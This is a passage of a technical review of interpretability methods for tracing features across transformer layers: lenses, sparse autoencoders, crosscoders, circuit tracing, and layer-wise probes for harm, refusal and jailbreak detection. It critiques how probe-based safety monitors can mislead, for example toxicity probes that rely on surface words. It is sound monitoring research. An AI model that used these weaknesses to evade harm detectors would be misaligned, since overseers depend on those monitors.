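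The fitting text often had the largest effect at the earliest layer tested, and early layers are where the Jacobian lens is supposed to improve most on the logit lens. For Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had the same largest feature for only 26% of prompts at layer 21, compared with 75% at layer 26. A trace might therefore show a concept appearing at layer 21 with one lens and at layer 26 with another, even though the activations are the same.

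He and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet run, a version of this test for safety audits. It would vary how often the fitting text discusses oversight and measure whether more discussion makes the lens show more signs of evaluation awareness for the same activations. Until someone runs the test, an auditor who finds "fictional" in a transcript can at least fit a second lens on different kinds of text and check whether the word still appears, and at the same layers.

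## Matching a feature between layers and finding what writes it

A harmfulness probe that works at layer 10 and another that works at layer 20 may detect different things. The first could respond to alarming words and the second to an upcoming refusal, and their scores would still form one smooth curve. Testing each probe at the other's layer, as in the grid described earlier, shows whether its direction transfers. If it doesn't, the model may have moved the same feature to a new direction or replaced it with a different feature. To distinguish these cases, researchers trace features from layer to layer and look for the parts of the network that write them.

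### A direction that turns a little at each layer

Suppose a feature for harm has a strength of 2 at every layer from 10 to 20, but its direction turns by 9 degrees per layer, from (1, 0) at layer 10 to (0, 1) at layer 20. The cosine similarity is 0.99 between neighbouring layers, 0.71 between layers five apart, and 0 between layers 10 and 20. A probe that uses the layer 10 direction at every layer scores 2 at layer 10, 1.4 at layer 15 and 0 at layer 20, so the feature seems to fade even though its strength stays the same.

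Matching each layer only to the next avoids this mistake, since each pair of matched directions has a cosine of 0.99. But it can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose (1, 0) means harm and (0, 1) means refusal at every layer, and the model gradually shifts from the first to the second. The chain of matches would contain the same directions as before, but it would start at harm and end at refusal.

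It helps to check whether other features turn the same way. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tracked the directions of mathematical concepts across the layers of four models. A concept's directions at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers, but the concepts' similarities to each other hardly changed. A single rotation-like map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the directions of the remaining quarter four layers away with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming the directions stayed fixed. Much of the drift was therefore a change of coordinates that all the concepts shared. The agreement may be somewhat inflated because the activations at every layer came from the same texts and so shared sampling noise.

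A concept's direction can turn much further while the concept is still forming. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the directions at the start and end of formation for 17 concepts in 29 models. The two directions were almost perpendicular in 15.4% of the 493 cases, so a probe trained at the start would miss the final direction.

Drift also affects comparisons between two features. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends calculating the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. Averaging each feature's directions across layers first can hide a close relationship, because it mixes vectors that are nearly perpendicular.

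### Splitting an activation into parts

Following features one by one requires a list of them at each layer. A sparse autoencoder learns such a list without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc calculates a strength for every feature, and the function σ sets most strengths to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and a commonly used set of autoencoders for this model has about 16,000 features at each layer.

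Researchers usually train each layer's autoencoder separately, so feature 500 at layer 10 has no special connection to feature 500 at layer 11. Identifying which features correspond across layers requires a matching method.

### Linking a feature to its predecessors

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, matched features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which requires no text data. They took a feature in the residual stream after a layer and looked for its closest match in three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The similarities suggest where the feature came from:

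| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the attention or feed-forward output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then modified |
| Low | High | Newly created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph. One graph from Laptev and colleagues ends in a layer-24 feature for particle physics. At layer 7, the feature in the chain had a similarity of 0.82 to a feed-forward feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 to a feature about dark matter in the earlier residual stream. They classify the layer-7 feature as modified, although a low match in the stream and a high one in the feed-forward output would normally mean it was newly created. The thresholds for "high" and "low" vary by layer, so deciding whether a feature is new takes some judgement.

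Laptev and colleagues then checked the matches on real text by recording which of a feature's matched predecessors were active when the feature was. In Gemma 2 2B, the most common result was that none were. After layer 18, fewer features came from the feed-forward output alone and more came from the earlier stream, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. Attention rarely appeared as a source in Gemma but often did in a Llama model. They suspect that the attention autoencoders they had trained for Gemma were poor. If so, the difference is due more to the autoencoders than to the models.

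The causal link was tested by removing the predecessor's contribution from the activation and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. In most cases, though, the later feature switched off completely only when every active predecessor was removed.

Flow graphs also helped with steering. Laptev and colleagues started from ten features related to physics, added their matches at other layers, and suppressed them all while the model completed a sentence about theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini scored the text for topic and coherence. Small changes spread over many layers suppressed the topic better than a change at a single layer, and the result depended less on choosing the right strength. When they promoted topics instead, acting on many layers strengthened the topic but could make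 the text less coherent. The topics included religion, weddings and anger, so these results don't show how well the method would control deception or refusal.

The subject of the features can also change along a chain. In the graph, a layer-12 feature for mentions of London had predecessors related to fashion, which may explain why earlier research found that steering strongly with the London feature produced text about fashion and exhibitions. An auditor should therefore read the labels at every step and not assume that the first and last features mean the same thing.

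Strongly matched features tend to have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically written descriptions of matched features and found an average similarity of 0.682 for very strong matches and 0.157 for weak ones. But the strong matches were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott", so they are weak evidence that the method can follow something as abstract as deception.

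### Where decoder similarity fails

A feature can also form from two others that don't resemble it much. Suppose a "dangerous request" feature switches on when the activation's score along its direction exceeds 1. The stream already contains a "bomb" feature, and the feed-forward step adds a "wants instructions" feature. Each has a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the new direction, so a search for cosines above 0.7 would miss both. Either one alone gives a score of only 0.6, but together they give 1.2, which is enough to switch the new feature on.

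Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They described each as a triple, in which a prior feature s and a feed-forward update u together predict a later feature t. To rank the triples, they calculated

interaction = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

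where E[t | s, u] is the average strength of t when both s and u are active. Suppose t averages 2.0 when both are active, 0.3 when s is, 0.4 when u is, and 0.2 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The interaction is (2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2) / 0.5, or 3. Subtracting the separate averages keeps a triple from ranking highly just because its features are common.

After processing 20 million tokens, the researchers had 262,735 triples. For each triple, they found tokens where s and u were both active, removed u from the feed-forward output and measured the change in t. In 38,125 triples, t changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong triples, s and t had a cosine below 0.7, and so did u and t. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.4, matching by cosine would have missed 62.1% of the strong triples.

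A close match is still fairly good evidence of a link. Among triples where u and t had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% passed the removal test, compared with 14.5% of all triples. However, failing to find a close match is poor evidence that a feature is new.

The 88% figure counts triples, and the same update can appear in many of them with different prior features, so the share of distinct links missed could be higher or lower. Laptev and colleagues also use the closest match with thresholds set for each layer, not a fixed cutoff of 0.7. The main test removed only u, so it shows that the update matters when s is present, but not that s is necessary. A smaller experiment partly addresses this. When Droste and colleagues removed the prior feature in 4,096 highly ranked pairs, the update feature changed strongly in 91.9% of them.

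The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B. The test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22, and 53.6% of the strong ones had both cosines below 0.7. Choosing the same number of triples by the similarity between update and target would have found 68.2% of the strong ones, compared with only 13.8% when choosing by the similarity between the prior feature and the target.

### One set of features for many layers

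A crosscoder avoids matching separate lists by learning one list for all layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on every layer of an 18-layer model. It adds up evidence from all the layers to calculate one set of feature strengths, and then reconstructs each layer from that set:

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(l) h(l) + b_enc)

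ĥ(l) = W_dec(l) f + b_dec(l)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty, which charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the length of its decoder vector at each layer:

loss = Σ |h(l) − ĥ(l)|² + Σ fᵢ |W_dec,ᵢ(l)|

A feature is identified across layers by the inputs it is active on. It has a separate decoder vector at each layer, so its direction can change between layers while it remains the same feature.

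The lengths of the decoder vectors show how the feature rises and decays across layers. If the lengths at six successive layers are 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, the feature appears at the second layer, peaks at the fourth and is nearly gone by the sixth. When a prompt activates the feature with a strength of 3, its contribution to each layer is three times the length of that layer's decoder vector. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training, so the general growth of the residual stream should not distort this pattern.

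Most features in Lindsey and colleagues' model peaked at one layer and weakened in the layers before and after it, often gradually. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance but still drifted substantially, even where the decoder vectors stayed long. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise doesn't show that several layers built the feature together, since one layer might create it and the next amplify it.

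The profile describes a feature in general, not how it develops across the layers in a particular prompt. A single strength multiplies the feature's decoder vectors at every layer, so the profile has the same shape whenever the feature is active. It could not show, for example, that a jailbreak had delayed the recognition of harm by five layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the stream before a feed-forward step and on the output of that step. The features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those in both places, and those only in the output, which the step had newly computed. For example, one new feature responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its inputs were features for particular words such as "special". Many features in both places had quite different directions before and after the step. The step seems to pass them on in a new direction,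 which may explain some of the drift.

### What newer crosscoders change

A long decoder vector shows that a feature helps to reconstruct a layer, but not that the crosscoder used that layer to detect it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately across eight middle layers. They used the same formula for both:

coherence = total over the layers / largest value at any one layer

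Coherence ranges from 1, if everything depends on one layer, to 8, if all the layers matter equally. It averaged above 7 when calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors. The second measure is how much the feature's strength changes when one layer's input is set to zero. If removing one layer changes it by 80%, another by 60%, two more by 10% each and the rest not at all, the coherence is the total change divided by the largest, 1.6 / 0.8, or 2. The standard crosscoder tested on Pythia-410M averaged about 2 on this measure.

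A broad profile alone is weak evidence that a feature is present at all eight layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so they don't provide independent evidence, and a crosscoder can detect a feature at one layer and use it to reconstruct all eight. The feature may still be present at the other layers.

Demou and colleagues built each feature's weights at all layers from a smaller set of shared components (factorisation) and randomly hid 5% of the layer inputs during training (masking). Coherence in the removal test roughly doubled, but only when they used both changes together. Part of that gain is expected, because masking trains the crosscoder to cope with the same kind of removal that the test uses.

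Classification is a more independent test. The table gives average F1 scores on six text classification tasks. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
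| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation accounts for the improvement in classification, but masking reverses part of it. Masking seems worthwhile mainly for finding features that depend on many layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model classified 3,319 of the 16,384 features in the factorised and masked version as meaningful concepts, up from 405 in the standard version. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, and the tasks covered subjects such as news topics and product reviews, not safety.

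In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) kept a separate feature list for each layer but trained each layer's active features to predict those of the next. Training started at the output and worked backwards. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest successors in the next layer received 54.5% of its connection weight, compared with 37.4% for a crosscoder and 23.1% for ordinary autoencoders.

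This makes chains easier to follow. One feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Another, for speech, split into one feature for what someone said and one for who said it. But a method trained to produce clear successors will tend to find them. Kaneko and colleagues treat their intervention results as the main independent evidence. They steered eight models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, adjusting the steering strength so that every method changed the output distribution by the same amount. Their method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 comparisons.

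### Circuit tracing

Matching shows which features resemble or predict each other. Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature contributed to a later one on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feed-forward steps of a model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer l is

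ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for all layers k up to l

where a(k) contains the strengths of the features that read layer k. A feature that persists for ten layers can then be one item that writes ten times, not ten items that someone has to match.

The replacement is imperfect. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's for only 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the remaining errors back as fixed corrections. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. All effects between features are now linear up to each feature's activation threshold, so they can be added up:

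contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

An earlier feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.0 to the later feature, while one with a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.1 adds −0.3. Drawing every contribution as an arrow gives an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next token. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

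The graph has two gaps that matter for safety work. Because attention patterns are held fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Some of the influence also passes through the error corrections, which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves how a transcoder divides its active features between layers, and it raised the share of influence passing through readable features from 57.7% to 61.7% on 100 prompts.

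The layer number of a transcoder feature gives the layer where the feature reads its input, not where it has its effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined open transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and found that features that didn't correspond to a single neuron generally had more than 80% of the length of their decoder vectors in later layers.

### What builds a probe's direction

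Because the residual stream is a sum, the simplest way to find what writes a direction is to project each component's contribution onto it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) did this for refusal. The feed-forward contributions were smaller and spread over many layers, and on harmless prompts the attention components tended to have zero or negative projections onto the refusal direction. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separates recognising harm from writing refusal by measuring whether a probe can read harmfulness from what an attention or feed-forward step adds to the stream, and whether that addition strengthens the refusal signal.

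Projection finds the last component to write a direction, but not what caused that component to write it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced these earlier causes in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* by building attribution graphs that end in a probe's score instead of the next token. They trained difference-in-means probes for toxicity, truthfulness, sentiment and reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

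For each probe, they started the graph at the "belief point", the layer with the largest one-step rise in the average probe score of positive examples. They also required the probe's accuracy there to be near its peak. This is one of several ways to define where a feature appears.

| Feature | Belief point in Gemma (26 layers) | Belief point in Llama (16 layers) | Probe accuracy in Gemma | Probe accuracy in Llama |
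|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

They built a second graph for the next token on the same prompts. Then they removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The results for Gemma were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
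|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents a concept and produces its output by separate mechanisms, but the table supports a weaker claim. They chose the first set of features because they were missing from the token's graph, so it is not surprising that removing them rarely changed the token. It is more informative that about 190 such features accounted for 60% of the toxicity score. The shared features mattered just as much for toxicity, and removing them nearly eliminated the truthfulness score.

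The graphs also show what the toxicity probe was detecting. Two of the most predictive features read the stream at layer 0. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each appeared in about half the prompts. The training data controlled for subject by pairing toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions, but the offensive words still differed, and the probe seems to rely heavily on them.

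The main features can be at layer 0 even though the belief point is at layer 22, because transcoder features can write to later layers. The words at the start may determine what a feed-forward step adds much later. The belief point would then mark where the score gets its largest boost, rather than where the model first recognises toxic language. A probe could already detect toxicity in early layers. In the examples that Palit and colleagues plotted, about 90% of the graph also stayed the same from one layer to the next, starting somewhere between layers 8 and 12.

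Growing activations can also move the belief point towards the output. They can raise a score even when the classes are no easier to separate, and if they grow by a constant percentage per layer, the largest increase is always at the last layer. Palit and colleagues subtract the score at layer 0, which doesn't correct for this growth. Growth alone is less likely to explain the belief point for truthfulness in Gemma, which is near the middle of the network.

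Another problem with the truthfulness probe is that its training data included statements about cities, and one of its most informative features responds to place names. Palit and colleagues call this feature a falsehood detector because it is sensitive to mismatches such as "The capital of France is Berlin", but it may respond to place names whether or not the statement is true. In Llama, the probe was only 55.2% accurate at its belief point, barely better than guessing. Only about 11 features were unique to the probe's graph, and removing them left the score unchanged at 0.11. Every curve has a steepest step, so the method gives a belief point even when the probe has found almost nothing.

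## Interpreting a signal that builds up with depth

A harm score that rises steadily through the layers may mean that the model gradually identifies a request as dangerous. The same curve can also arise when attention copies a judgement from another token, or when probes at later layers rely on an easier cue. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether the shape of the curve is informative beyond the score it reaches.

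### Measures of onset and shape

Let p(l) be a prompt's score at layer l of a network with L layers, and let τ be a threshold above which the score counts as harmful. Four measures describe most of what researchers report about such a curve:

- Onset is the first layer where p(l) > τ.
- Slope is the average change per layer, (p(L) − p(1)) / (L − 1).
- Monotonicity is the share of the L − 1 steps on which the score goes up.
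- Time on the harmful side is the share of layers where p(l) > τ.

Here are three invented prompts in an eight-layer network, with a threshold of 0.25:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0 |
| Onset | Layer 5 | Layer 1 | None |
| Slope | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0 |
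| Monotonicity | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Time on the harmful side | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Monotonicity ignores the height of the signal, so prompt B, which looks harmful at every layer, has the same monotonicity as the harmless prompt C. It also ignores the size of each step, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.3. Onset depends on the threshold τ. For prompt A, it moves to layer 4 if τ is 0.15 and to layer 6 if τ is 0.35. The belief point, which marks the steepest step, needs no threshold but has the problems described earlier.

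Shuffling the layers changes the signal's onset, slope and monotonicity, but not the number of layers in which it is on the harmful side. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses this as a control, alongside shuffled labels, an untrained network and several ways of projecting the activations. If a detector works just as well with the layers out of order, it isn't using how the signal developed.

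### A steady rise for harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* makes the strongest claim for shape. It fitted a separate harm direction at every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using linear discriminant analysis. This method starts from the difference in means and corrects it for the spread within each class:

v(l) ∝ S(l)⁻¹ (μ_harm(l) − μ_safe(l))

Here S(l) is the within-class covariance matrix. A prompt's score is the cosine between v(l) and the activation at the last token, so the growth of activation norms with depth cannot cause the rise in scores across layers. Without this normalisation, the detector described below lost about 2 points of F1.

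In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, harmful prompts scored close to zero until about layer 8, then climbed to 0.4 or more by the end. Scores for benign prompts stayed flat or oscillated around zero. Average monotonicity was 0.49 for benign prompts, about what chance would give, and 0.58 to 0.83 for seven categories of harm.

The paper's detector, HERALD, classifies prompts from seven summaries of this curve, including onset, monotonicity and total rise. With OLMo2-7B, it reached an average F1 of 89.3 on eight benchmarks. The final score alone gave 87.8, so the curve's height at the last layer accounts for nearly all the performance. The gap was a little wider on a jailbreak benchmark, 98.4 against 96.3. The paper also gives two different results, 89.1 and 88.4, for what appears to be the same classifier without the onset feature, so differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

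The paper's onset figures fit poorly with its explanation of the jailbreak result, which is that these prompts hide their intent and the model uncovers it gradually. A hidden intention should take longer to recognise than an open one, but in Llama the average onset was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks and layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests. The early signal may instead reflect the elaborate wording typical of jailbreaks, which a probe can detect in early layers. The paper also acknowledges that the jailbreak benchmark shares source material with the training data.

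In a control where a random direction replaced each layer's harm direction, HERALD still reached an F1 of 77 to 80, so much of the detector's performance doesn't depend on tracking harm. The paper's theoretical argument is meant to explain why harmful prompts score higher with depth, but it assumes that they do.

Nor do all models show a steady rise. In Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) found that the jailbreak signal peaked around layer 66 and then fell.

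### Separating position from motion

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, went further and discarded the activations themselves. Their classifier sees only the change that each layer makes at each token t:

d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l)

Subtraction is meant to remove whatever persists from layer to layer, such as the identity of a word, and leave what each layer adds. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, takes in these changes for all tokens and layers. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one toxicity dataset and tested it on another, ToxiGen, which is designed to defeat classifiers that rely on keywords. For Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM reached 84.23% accuracy, compared with 79.62% for a linear probe.

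About half of this gain came from reading the whole sequence, since the same LSTM scored 81.99% on the original activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the LSTM scored higher on the original activations (83.48%) than on the changes (82.28%), while the linear probe scored 72.58%. Across the four models, using changes instead of activations shifted ToxiGen accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.2 points.

The changes also contain more information about position than the method's name suggests. Adding them up over the layers gives

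Σ d(t, l) = h(t, L) − h(t, 0)

so a classifier that keeps a running total can recover the final activation, apart from the vector the token started with. When Damirchi and colleagues used only simple measures of motion, such as the length of each step or the angle between successive steps, none was a consistent predictor of correct answers on reasoning benchmarks.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, designed their experiment to separate the two kinds of information. They used nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks, and read the last token of each prompt. At every layer, they measured how far the activation lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. They did this in three ways: by comparing distances to the two class means, by comparing distances to the nearest examples of each class, and with logistic regression. They then divided their summaries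 of the resulting curves into three groups:

- Position includes the final distance, the most unsafe distance and the share of layers on the unsafe side.
- Motion is the total movement towards the unsafe side, over all layers and over the last third.
- Shape includes the first crossing of the boundary, the length of the path and how direct it was.

The table gives the average AUROC for each group. For the unseen benchmarks, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

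| Summaries used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks | Three hardest unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Motion | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.690 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

The classifier does fairly well using motion alone, but this doesn't make motion a separate source of information. A prompt that starts 1 unit on the safe side and ends 3 units on the unsafe side must have moved at least 4 units towards the unsafe side, so its total movement partly indicates where it ended. Adding the other summaries to a classifier that already had position corrected only 108 of 23,481 predictions and spoiled 62.

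Results on a different feature support the same conclusion. For detecting hallucinations, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.773 for 12 measures of trajectory shape, compared with 0.952 for a simple linear probe.

### Where the three studies agree and conflict

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Sim and Park count the net change from the first layer to the last as position, while *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* counts it as part of the rise. Under either definition, the final score and the average over layers measure position, and HERALD reached 88.1 of its 89.3 points with those two alone. Its results therefore match Geometry-Lite's finding that position matters most.

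Sim and Park's results also conflict less with *Truth as a Trajectory* than they seem to, because they tested an adapted version of its method. Their LSTM used the changes at the last token only, to match the other methods' input. It had an AUROC of 0.945 on familiar benchmarks, a little below Geometry-Lite, and 0.897 on unseen ones, where Geometry-Lite had 0.898. The original method uses every token, which can improve accuracy. When Damirchi and colleagues trained on one set of reasoning questions, accuracy on other datasets averaged 79.31% with all tokens and 73.68% with only the last. With another training set, the averages were nearly equal, at 76.34% and 76.08%.

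Damirchi and colleagues also found that an LSTM transferred better than a classifier that ignored the order of the changes. But the order included both tokens and layers, so the result doesn't show that the order of the layers explains the better transfer.

Results conflict on whether onset and monotonicity improve detection. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a gain, mainly on jailbreaks. In Geometry-Lite, shape measures that include the first crossing gave no gain on average. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, at a false-positive rate of 5%, position alone caught 29.8% of unsafe prompts, position with motion 30.4%, and all the summaries together 29.1%. Together, the two studies suggest that shape adds little to position on average but may help with some jailbreaks.

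One of Sim and Park's comparisons is weaker evidence against a gradual rise than it seems. They found that, in the last third of the layers, the separation between safe and unsafe prompts (the gap relative to the spread) was only 4.7% as large for single steps as for position. But if a gap of 2 builds up evenly over 20 layers, each step contributes 0.1, or 5% of the total. A small difference per step is therefore compatible with a gradual rise. The ablation in the table is better evidence, because it tests whether motion improves the classification.

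### What survives on new data

Sim and Park used the same kind of separation to examine how well each type of boundary transfers. With logistic regression, the separation averaged 2.70 on the six training benchmarks but only about 1.2 on the unseen one, and the boundary kept 0.43 of its separation on average. With the difference-in-means direction, the separation rose from about 1.0 to about 1.2. It can rise because some of the unseen benchmarks are easier than the training mixture. On the three hardest, logistic regression kept 0.31 of its separation and the difference in means kept 0.92.

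The two-number example used earlier to compare these probes shows how this can happen. There, logistic regression subtracted 0.8 times the second number to cancel shared noise, which raised the separation from 1 to 1.67. Suppose the two numbers are uncorrelated in a new dataset. The subtraction then adds noise, which raises the standard deviation to √(1 + 0.8²), or 1.28, and the separation falls to 0.78, 47% of its earlier value. The difference in means ignores the second number, so its separation is 1 in both datasets.

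When Sim and Park combined the scores from all layers, class means and the other kind of probe both had an average AUROC of 0.889 on unseen benchmarks. Class means did better on some benchmarks (0.877 against 0.799 on ToxicChat) and worse on others (0.868 against 0.933 on DoNotAnswer). Their main advantage is that their performance on the training data is a more realistic forecast of their performance on unseen data.

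A trace from logistic regression, scored on data like its training data, can make a feature look more than twice as well separated as it will be on new prompts. The exaggeration might also vary with depth, which would change the curve's shape as well as its height. Sim and Park averaged over the last third of the layers, so their test doesn't show whether this happens. Scoring each layer on a dataset left out of the fitting, and plotting a difference-in-means curve beside the logistic regression curve, would make the trace more reliable. If the two curves rise at different layers, the rise may come from how the probe was fitted rather than from the model.

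Probes for narrow kinds of harm can be much less accurate on new data. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes for subcategories of harm on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. Their average accuracy was 89% on familiar test data and 60% on new data.

### Why reported depths differ

Some studies place safety-related features in the middle of the network and others at the very end. The best-known claim for the middle comes from Li and colleagues, who introduced the term "safety layers" at ICLR 2025. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), they first used cosine similarity to compare the model's activations for harmful and ordinary prompts at each layer, and looked for the layers where the two began to differ. They then scaled layers in this range and refined the boundaries by measuring how this changed refusals of harmless requests.

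*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the first step with random pairs of prompts. Some pairs contained two ordinary instructions, and others combined an ordinary instruction with a jailbreak. The similarity curves for the two kinds of pair overlapped in the lower layers and then separated. The paper concludes that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, but the curves don't establish this.

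Suppose the activations for all prompts share a component of length 10, and those for harmful prompts have an extra component of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between an ordinary prompt and a harmful one is then 10/√101, or 0.995, which is hard to distinguish from 1 on a plot. A probe could still separate the classes perfectly by reading the extra component. If that component grows to 5 in the middle layers, the cosine falls to 0.89 and the gap becomes visible. The similarity curve therefore shows when the extra component becomes a noticeable share of the whole activation, which can be many layers after a probe could first detect it.

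In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) conclude that information about self-harm "crystallizes" in the final 3% to 7% of the layers. They trained probes on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to recognise social media posts about self-harm. In every model and on both datasets, the best probe was at the last or next-to-last layer.

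The best layer is where a curve peaks, which can depend on the metric, and the signal may have been strong long before that. In Llama 3.2-3B, on the dataset with clearer labels, AUROC peaked at layer 27 of 28. For the same posts and token, the separation along the difference-in-means direction peaked halfway through the model, at layer 14 (2.20), and was slightly lower at layer 27 (2.08).

Preprocessing can also shift the peak. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't normalise the activations and used the same regularisation at every layer. If all activations double in length, a probe can produce the same scores with weights half as large, which cuts the regularisation penalty to a quarter. Because norms tend to grow with depth, regularisation may have constrained probes less at late layers.

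In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens measured how much such choices matter. He ranked 16 task categories by the depth at which probes could detect them in four models. Using raw activations instead of standardised ones gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.287 with the original, and scaling each example to the same length lowered the correlation to 0.101. With only 215 prompts, some of this instability is probably noise. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category appears early, midway or late.

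Even within one model, the layer at which a signal appears can vary with the kind of harm being labelled. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports an average onset of layer 9.1 for violence and 19.4 for social stereotypes. In the same model, *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) found that the sparse autoencoder features that respond to harmful requests mostly concerned harmful intent and deception at layer 11 and broader violations of safety policy at layer 15. A post describing the writer's own distress is a different case again, since it may not request anything the model should refuse.

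The studies also read different tokens. Sim and Park used the last token of a chat prompt, where the model is about to reply. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used the last token of a social media post, which can be any word or symbol, and the model's next task is to continue the post. A late peak might partly reflect the model preparing to write more about the same subject, though they didn't test this.

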